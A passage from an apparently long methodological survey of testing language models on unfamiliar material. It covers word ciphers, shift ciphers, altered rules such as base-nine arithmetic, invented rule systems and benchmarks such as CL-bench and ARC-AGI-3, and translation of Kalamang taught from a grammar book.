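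The prompts had no instructions, only enciphered inputs with their answers in plain English. In one prompt, the phrase "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations" from a film review became "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody", and the review was labelled "negative". "Swift" stood for "to" throughout the prompt.

Fang and colleagues used film reviews (SST-2), beauty product reviews (Amazon), a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and a test of choosing which of two nouns fits a gap (WinoGrande). The table gives percentage accuracy with 20 examples, first for the irreversible control and then for the reversible cipher.

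| Test and shuffle rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 0.5 | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon, 0.6 | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 0.3 | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 0.1 | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

Every model did better with the reversible cipher on the two review sets, by 3.0 to 7.6 points on Amazon and 3.7 to 5.0 on SST-2, and all eight gaps were statistically significant. The gaps on WinoGrande were close to zero. Results on HellaSwag were mixed. Qwen scored 9.5 points higher with the reversible cipher, but OLMo scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is weak evidence either way.

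More examples helped Llama on the Amazon reviews, where its gap grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50. The gap stayed small on the other two tests. The Amazon gap was largest at shuffle rates between about 0.4 and 0.6. With few changed words there is little to learn, and above about 0.7 too little of the text is left intact for the model to learn from.

The gaps are good evidence that models learn something from a consistent cipher, but they may be learning which enciphered words go with which label rather than the cipher itself. If "terrible" always becomes "Moody", a model can notice that reviews containing "Moody" are usually negative without connecting the word to "terrible". The choice of examples makes this easier, because it ensures that many of the changed words in the test review have already appeared next to a label. This shortcut fits the pattern of gaps, since it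 works for sentiment but not for WinoGrande, where no word is linked to a particular answer. It doesn't explain Qwen's gain on HellaSwag. Fang and colleagues suspected that the two harder tests were too complex and tried enciphering only nouns, with mixed results. WinoGrande also had by far the lowest shuffle rate, so the models had less to learn.

The gap between the two versions did not grow with model size. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than the 8B model on both, by about the same amount. Instruction tuning had a similar effect. Pan and colleagues, using arbitrary labels, had found that task learning grows with model size, so the two methods give conflicting results, or at least measure different abilities. One possible reason is that a larger model also makes better use of the readable words, which raises its score on the control too.

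Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of deciphering inside Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Logit Lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. They chose 30 common words from the Amazon reviews, paired each with a substitute, and looked at the ranking just before each substitute appeared. For each pair they calculated:

rank difference = rank of the original word − rank of its substitute

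A positive value means the model ranks the substitute as the more likely next word. In the deeper layers, the difference rose from negative to positive as the model saw more of the reversible cipher, but showed no trend with the irreversible one. Fang and colleagues call the evidence promising but weak. Repetition could explain some of the rise, because the reversible cipher repeats the same substitute and models tend to predict words that have recently appeared. The irreversible control doesn't rule this out, because it used a different word nearly every time.

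### What the remaining words give away

The controls show how well a model can do without any cipher to learn. Gemma 2 scored 80.8% on the irreversibly scrambled Amazon reviews, where guessing would give about 50%. A consistent cipher added only 4.2 points, so most of the model's success must have come from the words left in plain English. In one review, "didn't really notice anything special" lost its last word and part of "didn't", but the remaining "really notice anything" still sounds like a complaint.

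Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas show how much a model can recover from such remnants. They put their nonsense words into a report about American football on the day it appeared online, so that no model could have trained on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "had 88 receptions for 884 yards". The two numbers and the sentence structure were enough to suggest football. But the model named the wrong teams, and it changed the player's seven years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth", which would have reversed the answer in a sentiment test.

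A single readable word can make a scrambled text much easier to translate. In another test, OpenAI's o3 tried to translate a scrambled Reddit post that asked whether a Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. It understood that someone was worried about food from a grocery shop, but got many details wrong. The researchers then restored one word, "Netherlands", and the new translation was close to the original, except that it called the meat beef. The restored word let o3 apply what it knew about Dutch food to the rest of the post.

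Replacing every word in a text leaves its grammar intact. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped all the words in some English test sentences one to one onto made-up words, then compared the internal components that models used for the two versions. The components responded mainly to sentence structure and depended only slightly on familiar words or meanings. Much of the machinery that processes English therefore still applies to text in a word cipher. An experimenter can find out which words a model relies on most by replacing one class at a time. Zimmerman and colleagues do this with versions of English that change only the content words, only the function words (such as "of" and "will"), or only the verbs.

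### Common ciphers and likely sentences

Models also have priors about the ciphers themselves. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) is the classic demonstration, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so the same procedure works for all 25 possible shifts. The prompt gave the size of the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. It decoded less than 3% with any of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2. The three shifts it could decode are also the three most common in a large collection of web text, where a shift of 13 appears about 60 times as often as a shift of 2.

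Difficulty can't explain the pattern, since a shift of 2 is about as hard as a shift of 3. Poor spelling can't explain it either, because both models spelled more than 99% of 1,000 words correctly. The same pattern appeared with Pig Latin, a children's code in which "there" becomes "erethay". GPT-4 converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin correctly, but only 13% into a version the researchers invented, which ends words in "-uv" instead of "-ay".

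The hidden sentence mattered as well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 sentences when they came from news reports and 13% when they were improbable strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The letter-by-letter procedure is identical in both cases. The explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* uses Bayes' rule, by which the best output for a given input is the one that maximises:

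P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term measures how well a proposed answer fits the ciphertext, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits the ciphertext, so the second term shouldn't change the result. It does when the model can't map the letters reliably, because several answers then score well on the first term and the model favours the most natural-sounding one. With a shift of 8, GPT-4 turned "But this time, there may also be another reason" into "Say what you, think and then be silent", which is nearly fluent but unrelated to the message.

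These models answered without writing out intermediate steps, and the study did not claim that they could not do the tasks. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) repeated the test with step-by-step reasoning. Shift ciphers were useful because a longer shift takes more steps but isn't necessarily rarer, so the researchers could separate difficulty from familiarity. They found that accuracy depended on the probability of the answer, memorisation, and errors made during the reasoning.

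A good test uses a new, randomly generated key and includes some improbable sentences. An average over well-known ciphers can be very misleading. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 solved 77% of simple ciphers, but it failed on nearly all the rarer shifts in *Embers of Autoregression*.

### Decryption by newer models

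The most detailed results from 2025 come from Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*. They enciphered each of 262 invented records, such as a sentence giving someone's name and passport number, in nine ways. The models saw three records in both plain and enciphered form and had to decipher a fourth exactly. For a simple letter cipher, a solver who knew no English could do this by lining up the letters of the plain and enciphered versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the 18 models on five of the ciphers, and their averages over all nine.

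| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 |
| Atbash (A becomes Z, B becomes Y) | 75.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 |
| Text written backwards | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 |
| Vigenère (a keyword varies the shift) | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Average of all nine | 45.1 | 40.6 | 25.9 |

Swapping neighbouring characters is very simple, so the models' low scores on it suggest that familiarity still mattered, although Li and colleagues didn't measure how common each cipher is. Telling the models which cipher they faced raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 31.8 points and Claude's by only 5.3. DeepSeek-R1 evidently had trouble identifying the cipher, while Claude's remaining errors came mostly from applying it incorrectly.

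The models also used their knowledge of English to fill in what they hadn't decoded. They often replaced a word with a synonym, a mistake that decoding letter by letter wouldn't produce. To reduce this guessing, Li and colleagues took the 40 most predictable records and added noise to the text before enciphering it. Claude's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and the score of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24.3% to 5.8%. The ciphers were the same, so much of the original success probably depended on predictable text, though noise may also make a text harder to copy accurately. Accuracy also fell when the cipher covered numbers as well as letters, perhaps because digits are much harder than words to guess from context.

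When a model fails on ciphertext, it may have missed a pattern, or there may have been no pattern to find. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark in which models identify the type of cipher without hints, checks this by giving the same ciphertexts to conventional machine-learning programs that work from numerical summaries of the text. If these programs succeed where a language model fails, the ciphertext must have contained enough information to identify the type of cipher. The irreversible cipher is the opposite control, showing how a model scores when there is nothing to decode.

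By 2026, researchers were testing models on far harder ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) describes Vigenère, the hardest cipher in *CipherBank*, as a toy, breakable since the nineteenth century. Its own 191 tasks come mostly from competitions to set modern encryption standards. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the main results. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical weaknesses. They also broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes with no published practical attack, and found an error in a published security proof. In September, *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported that another Anthropic model had solved an old numerical cipher, although a reader questioned whether the cipher appears in the original 1653 book.

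These systems worked as agents over many steps, which is very different from translating a passage in a single reply. But an agent that can attack modern encryption should have little trouble writing a program to search for the key to a letter cipher, a standard exercise for students. GPT-5.1's failure to decipher the *RASHID* passages is therefore weak evidence of what newer models can do. Experimenters who rely on a letter cipher would need to repeat the deciphering test on each model they study, with the same tools and amount of reasoning the model has in the main experiment.

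## Writing a fictional or altered rule system

A fictional or altered rule system changes the right answer to a problem but keeps the text in plain English, unlike a respelled language or an enciphered review, which only hides the words. An experimenter can alter one rule of a system covered in the model's pretraining data, such as arithmetic or chess, or invent a whole system, such as the law of a fictional country.

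Altering a rule in a familiar task lets researchers compare the model's performance under the altered and usual rules, but the rest of the task stays familiar. An invented system removes more of the prior but has no ordinary version to compare it with, so a low score may only mean that the system is complicated.

### Changing one rule of a familiar task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of altered rules, treats a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that turns an input into an output, where *w* is the "world", or the conditions assumed in the task. The default world has the conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text, such as base ten for addition. A counterfactual world changes one of these conditions but keeps the general method of solution. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well in both worlds if they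 are equally hard.

For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base ten. In base nine, a column carries at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column gives 5 + 6, which is one nine and two left over, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1. The left-hand column gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums. A model that answers 81 in base nine has defaulted to base ten.

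Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks of this kind:

- adding numbers
- predicting what a program will output
- writing programs
- finding the subject and verb of a sentence
- drawing logical conclusions
- locating objects from compass directions
- drawing objects with code
- fingering chords on a guitar or ukulele
- naming notes in well-known melodies
- judging whether chess openings are legal
- completing a set in the card game SET

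The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on six of them when it reasoned step by step. The last column gives its score on an easier question that tested whether it had understood the changed rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting program output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
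| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a SET | One of the four matching rules reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Locating objects | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

The easier question matters because a model might fail simply by overlooking the new condition. For base nine, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes next, so the answer after 18 should be 20, not 19. For the programming task, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1. Item 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. GPT-4 got about 90% of these questions right in both tasks, so misunderstanding the change can explain only a small part of its drop in accuracy. The weaker GPT-3.5 passed only 25.9% of the ThonPy checks, so its 10.6%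 on the full task reveals little about its reasoning.

A changed rule can also make a task harder, and Wu and colleagues concede that they couldn't match difficulty exactly. Base eleven needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average. (Critics have made a similar objection to tests that use analogies in a shuffled alphabet.) But difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because familiarity evidently helped even among the altered versions. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base eight and 74.0% in base sixteen, which programmers use, compared with 38.6% in base nine and 56.5% in base eleven, which hardly anyone uses.

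These conditions are uncommon rather than unseen, since some real programming languages count from 1. Some changes are also easy to undo. For example, the logic task makes premises false by replacing words, so a statement about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could put "dogs" back and solve the familiar problem, which may be why its score fell so little.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88.4% on addition in base nine and 99.9% in base ten, narrowing the gap from about 60 points to under 12. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, but the improvement shows that GPT-4 could learn much of what it had lacked.

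All of these results are from early 2023, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 11 tasks on current models. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on slightly newer models, using 125 rules with ten questions each. Most of the rules adapt existing ones. The researchers redefined mathematical symbols, adjusted rules from logic textbooks, and changed the steps of little-known ciphers. They aimed for "knowledge orthogonality", meaning that the stated rule determines the answer and background knowledge only helps with the reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy for three models.

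| Category | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined operations | 88.8 | 86.0 | 55.6 |
| Altered logic | 63.2 | 52.4 | 39.2 |
| Altered ciphers | 82.8 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| Puzzles | 36.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| Fictional worlds | 92.8 | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Overall | 72.9 | 58.0 | 38.6 |

The high scores on fictional worlds are hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues took the settings from 25 existing films, games, television series and anime, which a model may well have read about, and the questions are multiple-choice. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 85.6% of the questions correctly but solved only 6% of the puzzles.

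This category does show why it helps to know in advance which mistake a prior would cause. Ma and colleagues wrote questions whose answers in the story differ from those in real life, and counted how often models gave the real-life answer. o1-preview got 7.2% of questions wrong and gave the real-life answer to 5.2%, so most of its errors were the ones a model relying on real-world knowledge would make. In 2026, *Absurd World* still found failures specific to rules that contradict a model's priors.

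### Invented systems written by experts

CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, is the largest collection of new material written by experts for this purpose. It has 500 "contexts", such as a rulebook, a manual or a body of experimental data, and 1,899 tasks that a model has to solve using them. A context and its task together average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest reach 65,000. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context, for a total of about 10,000 hours. About half of the tasks build on the solutions to earlier ones.

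The experts made the content new in three ways:

- **Inventing it.** One example is the complete legal system of a fictional country, with its own precedents. Another is a new programming language.
- **Changing real content.** Experts altered historical events, scientific definitions or technical documents.
- **Choosing obscure or very recent content.** This includes new research findings and manuals for newly released products.

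The last of these gives the weakest protection against prior knowledge, because a later model may have been trained on the same manual. Even content that a model probably hasn't memorised can concern familiar subjects. For example, one marking criterion that Dou and colleagues quote requires the production budget of a *Star Wars* film.

Ten models, all of which reasoned before answering, solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only a little, raising its score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

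Models averaged 11.8% on tasks where they had to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment, about 6 points less than when the context stated the rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the legal tasks that required finding and applying a provision in a set of regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and work out which principles applied. Both kinds of legal task used unfamiliar law, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the low scores.

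Most models also did worse on longer contexts, solving 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. Long contexts may also contain more complicated systems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Dou and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them. This is good evidence that the tasks need their contexts, though the way CL-bench scores answers makes it weaker than it looks.

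### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a score

Experts wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each CL-bench task, 16.6 on average. GPT-5.1 checks each answer against the list. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, so there is no partial credit.

In one task, the context was the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in which drone to send or where to send it. The response met two of the four criteria and scored zero.

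Simple arithmetic shows how severe this scoring is. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and its successes are independent of one another, then the chance of meeting all *n* criteria is *p*<sup>n</sup>. With 16.6 criteria and a 90% chance of meeting each one:

0.9<sup>16.6</sup> ≈ 0.17

That is almost exactly the average score on CL-bench. The same calculation for other values of *p* gives:

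| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 99% | 85% |

Real criteria aren't independent, so these figures don't show how many criteria the models met. A model that misreads a central rule will probably fail several criteria. If failures cluster like this, the models met fewer than 90% of the criteria. But if most tasks have one hard criterion and many easy ones, they may have met more.

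The arithmetic also affects how to read the no-context control. GPT-5.1 scored 0.9% without the context, which is about what a model would score if it met three quarters of the criteria. GPT-5.1 probably met far fewer, but the score is compatible with a large contribution from prior knowledge. The share of criteria met with and without the context would be much more informative.

Small improvements in a model can also raise its score a lot. Going from 92% to 97% on each criterion would raise the score from about 25% to 60%. The 23.7% record is from models released in 2025, so 2026 models may score higher. The research group Epoch AI charts newer results from the public leaderboard, both overall and by category. CL-bench has no human baseline, so even newer scores don't show how models compare with people who have studied the same material.

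### Rules and facts in large numbers

Experts can't write millions of rules by hand. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes RuleWorld, which has 4.94 million rules that are deliberately odd and don't contradict one another. For example, anyone who is happy goes to the forest, and anyone who enters a forest catches fire. A model told that Ana is happy should therefore conclude that she will catch fire. A question can require one rule, several separate rules or a chain of up to four steps.

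Yu and colleagues put 1,000 rules in the prompt and scored answers by exact match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 77.6% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72.8%. Questions that required chaining rules together were the hardest. When the rules were in English rather than logical notation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83% of the single-rule questions right but 64% of the chained ones, and GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 47%.

Much of the difficulty for models lies in finding the right rules. Yu and colleagues tested three other models, including GPT-5.1, on prompts that contained only the rules each question needed. The models' accuracy ranged from 74% to 90%, depending on the model and the notation. It fell when the prompt contained 100 rules and fell further with 1,000. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model can apply a strange rule should therefore also test it on prompts that contain only the rules each question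 needs.

The parallel real and invented worlds of *SynthWorlds* contain the same web of facts, and the same design would work for rules. In each world, models answer questions that require combining several facts, and navigate from page to page through links. *SynthWorlds* calls the benefit of real names the knowledge advantage gap:

gap = score with real names − score with invented names

Letting models look up the relevant documents narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *SynthWorlds* reports that a gap remained even when models could read the pages. A model given a fictional rulebook may likewise do worse because of the invented names, even when it has all the information it needs, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the rules were hard for it. One way to check would be to write the same statute for a real country and a fictional one and compare the scores.

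### Games without instructions

A test can also leave the model to discover the rules itself. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small handmade games with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, and use that knowledge in later levels. The designers left out words and cultural references. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

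ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The games were new, but the models repeatedly mistook them for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or other classics and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Removing familiar content from a test evidently doesn't stop a model from assuming familiar rules.

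Scores then rose quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, which also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize observed that it described each game as a compact set of logical rules. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the second setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

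The software around the model, known as a harness, also had a large effect on other models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's gain to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software for the near-perfect result, which is only partly right because scores in the standard setup also rose from 0.43% to 62.7% within the year. But the same model gained 37 points when it could remember its own reasoning, so a low score on an unfamiliar system may be a failure of memory even when the model can work out the rules.

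### Marking by program or by expert criteria

The right answers in RuleWorld and ARC-AGI-3 follow mechanically from the rules, whereas in CL-bench a model judges whether each answer meets criteria set by experts.

| | Program | Expert criteria applied by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable answers | Numbers, choices, moves, code that can run | Advice, explanations, plans, documents |
| Cost of a new item | Almost nothing | Hours of expert work |
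| Main source of error | The program and the written rules disagree | The criteria leave something out, or the marker misjudges |
| Can it check the reasoning? | Only if the answer must show each step in a fixed form | Yes, if the criteria cover it |

A program's verdicts can be consistent but wrong. For example, the written rule might say that a claim is valid "within 30 days", while the program rejects claims made on day 30. A model that counts day 30 as valid will then lose marks for a reasonable interpretation. To catch such cases, the experimenter can ask someone who hasn't seen the program to answer a sample of questions from the text alone, and then examine every answer that differs from the program's. Programming languages partly avoid this problem because running the code gives the answer. This is one attraction of esoteric programming languages, which are designed to be strange.

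A program that checks only the outcome can also pass a model that has the wrong rule. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. That level happened not to require the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them. The next level did, and the model never recovered. Follow-up questions that separate the right rule from plausible wrong ones are therefore worth including, even when the model's first answer is correct.

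Expert criteria can cover far more, but the model that marks the answers adds its own errors. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts found over 90% accurate. These figures are less impressive than they sound because most answers fail. If agreement refers to whole tasks, a marker that failed every answer would agree with a perfect one about 83% of the time. Reporting separately how often the marker passes a bad answer and how often it fails a good one would be more useful.

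Many fictional systems can use both automatic scoring and expert judgment. In a customs code, for example, a program can check the duty while experts judge the explanation. The experimenter should report the two scores separately, since a single total would not show whether the model had misapplied the rules or explained them badly.

### Requirements for a sound rule set

A small example shows what a rule set needs. Suppose an experimenter invents the fares for a ferry to the island of Orsel:

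1. A passenger pays 10 marks unless another rule applies.
2. A passenger aged 60 or over pays 20 marks.
3. A passenger who brings an animal pays 5 marks.

**The rules must be consistent.** These three conflict because they set two different fares, 20 marks and 5 marks, for a 70-year-old with a goat. The experimenter could fix this by adding a fourth rule that gives the age rule priority. With so few rules, a program can check every combination of age and animal and report any that produces two fares. In larger systems, where one rule's conclusion can trigger another rule, the program must also follow those chains.

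**The rules must be complete for the questions asked.** The ferry rules don't mention return tickets, which is fine if no question involves them. But rule 3 uses the phrase "an animal", so a question about someone with two goats would leave the model to guess whether the discount still applies. A model usually fills such gaps with its knowledge of real ferries. If the experimenter made the same assumption when writing the answer, the model would be marked correct for using its prior.

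**Each item must have one right answer.** "How could Ana pay less?" has several answers, such as bringing a goat or travelling before she turns 60. "How much does Ana, aged 70, pay if she brings a goat?" has one answer if the age rule takes priority, which is 20 marks. The question should also say how to write the answer. Otherwise exact-match scoring may reject "twenty marks" even though the model applied the rules correctly.

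**The system must be able to produce new items.** A published test may end up in the training text of later models. Changing the names and ages is an easy way to make new questions, but these rules distinguish only four kinds of passenger (younger or older, with or without an animal). A model that has seen all four can answer the rest by imitation, so it is better for the generator to vary the rules too. Ten possible age limits, ten possible fares for older passengers and two orders of priority would give 200 versions of the system, each with its own answers.

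**Some of the rules should contradict common sense.** If a rule matches ordinary practice, a model can guess the right answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that it read the rule. Ferries often charge older people less, so a model that relies on its prior will give Ana a discount.

The contrary rules should also have ordinary counterparts of the same difficulty. Older passengers could pay 20 marks in half of the versions and 5 in the other half, with the rest of the wording unchanged. Both versions require the same steps, so a lower score on the 20-mark version would suggest that the prior was the cause. Wu and colleagues couldn't compare base nine and base ten this cleanly, and RuleWorld doesn't allow such a comparison either, because all of its rules are strange. Mixing the two kinds of rules also keeps the model from learning that the right answer is always the opposite of what it expects.

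## Teaching the system in the prompt

The simplest way to teach a model an invented system is to put the rules, a word list, worked examples, or all three in the prompt. Depending on the material, the task tests whether the model can follow stated rules or infer unstated ones from examples.

Suppose an invented language makes a noun plural by adding *ka-* to the front, or *kar-* if the noun begins with a vowel.

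| Material | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Add *ka-* for the plural, or *kar-* before a vowel | Apply the rule to a new word |
| Word list | *mok* = dog, *ilu* = bird | Find the right word |
| Paired examples | *kamok* = dogs, *kasela* = rivers | Work out the rule, then apply it |

A model given only the word list has to guess the word for "birds". If it also has the rule, it can work out that the word is *karilu*. If it has the examples instead of the rule, it will probably write *kailu*, because neither example has a noun that begins with a vowel.

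Bafna and colleagues also count glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or function. Researchers who want good translations often combine several kinds of material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), for example, the prompt for Romansh, a language of Switzerland, has dictionary entries, paired sentences and a grammar excerpt. With such a mix, a right answer doesn't show which part of the prompt the model used.

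### What models learned from a grammar book

Kalamang, a Papuan language, is the best-known case of this problem. In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues presented Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark in which models translate between Kalamang and English using a word list, some translated sentences and a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser. Tanzer's team gave models excerpts from the grammar, and Google later put the whole book in the prompt for its Gemini models. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) report in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that models did fairly well in both studies, though not as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

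Visser's book contains more than 1,000 Kalamang sentences with English translations as well as explanations of the language's rules, and nobody had tested the two separately. The benchmark therefore did not establish that a model could learn a language from a description of its rules. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) split the book into its examples, about 18,000 words, and its explanations, about 81,000 words, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 100 sentences. The table shows its scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

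| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few examples chosen to match each sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more clearly and added glosses. Choosing examples that shared words with the sentence being translated worked even better for translation into Kalamang, and used a prompt of fewer than 1,000 words instead of about 100,000.

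The explanations did help compared with an empty prompt, but perhaps only because they mention Kalamang words. For example, one passage explains that *lenget*, "villager", comes from *leng*, "village". The explanations contained 35% of the different Kalamang words in the test, compared with 41% for the examples and 46% for the whole book. Across 17 kinds of prompt, this share accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang, and the equivalent share of English words accounted for 87% for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the vocabulary they supplied.

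Results from a much smaller model support this conclusion. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a conventional translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's example sentences but not its explanations. Fine-tuning took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 when translating into English, about 6 points lower than Gemini.

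Explanations could even lower scores when the model already knew some of the language. Gemini's translations into Guarani, a language of Paraguay, scored 26.6 with no teaching material, 25.8 with only a grammar's examples, 22.2 with the whole grammar and 19.3 with only its explanations. This test had 1,012 sentences, so it is more reliable than the Kalamang test.

Grammatical information did help with two other tasks when Aycock and colleagues replaced the book's explanations with a list of standard features, such as whether a language has definite articles (Kalamang doesn't). In one task, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words in the wrong order. With the list and the examples, it scored up to 3 points higher than with the examples alone and up to 8 points higher than with the whole book. In the other task, writing glosses, it labelled 46.1% of word parts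 correctly with the list and the examples, compared with 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. The 0.7-point gain over the examples alone could easily be chance, since the test had only 97 sentences.

Another 2024 study extended the one-book method to 16 languages. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes the study's translations into English from languages such as Chuvash and Dogri as almost usable, with chrF++ scores between 25 and 55, when the prompt had both dictionary entries and a full grammar. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) summarises the same work less favourably, saying that the grammars brought only modest gains for such long prompts.

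### Later tests of stated rules

The Kalamang results come from a 2024 model and use chrF++, which is a poor measure of whether a model has applied a grammar because it gives a lot of credit for the right words in the wrong order. Petty, Goe and Linzen avoided this problem by generating pairs of artificial languages in which every sentence has one correct translation, so they could score by exact match. Their prompts contained the rules and vocabulary of both languages but no example translations.

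Each rule gives the same phrase in both languages. In a simplified pairing of English and Japanese, one rule matches "verb, object" with "object, verb". Other rules supply the words, so "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*, or roughly "the box open". The test languages work the same way, but the words in both languages are invented.

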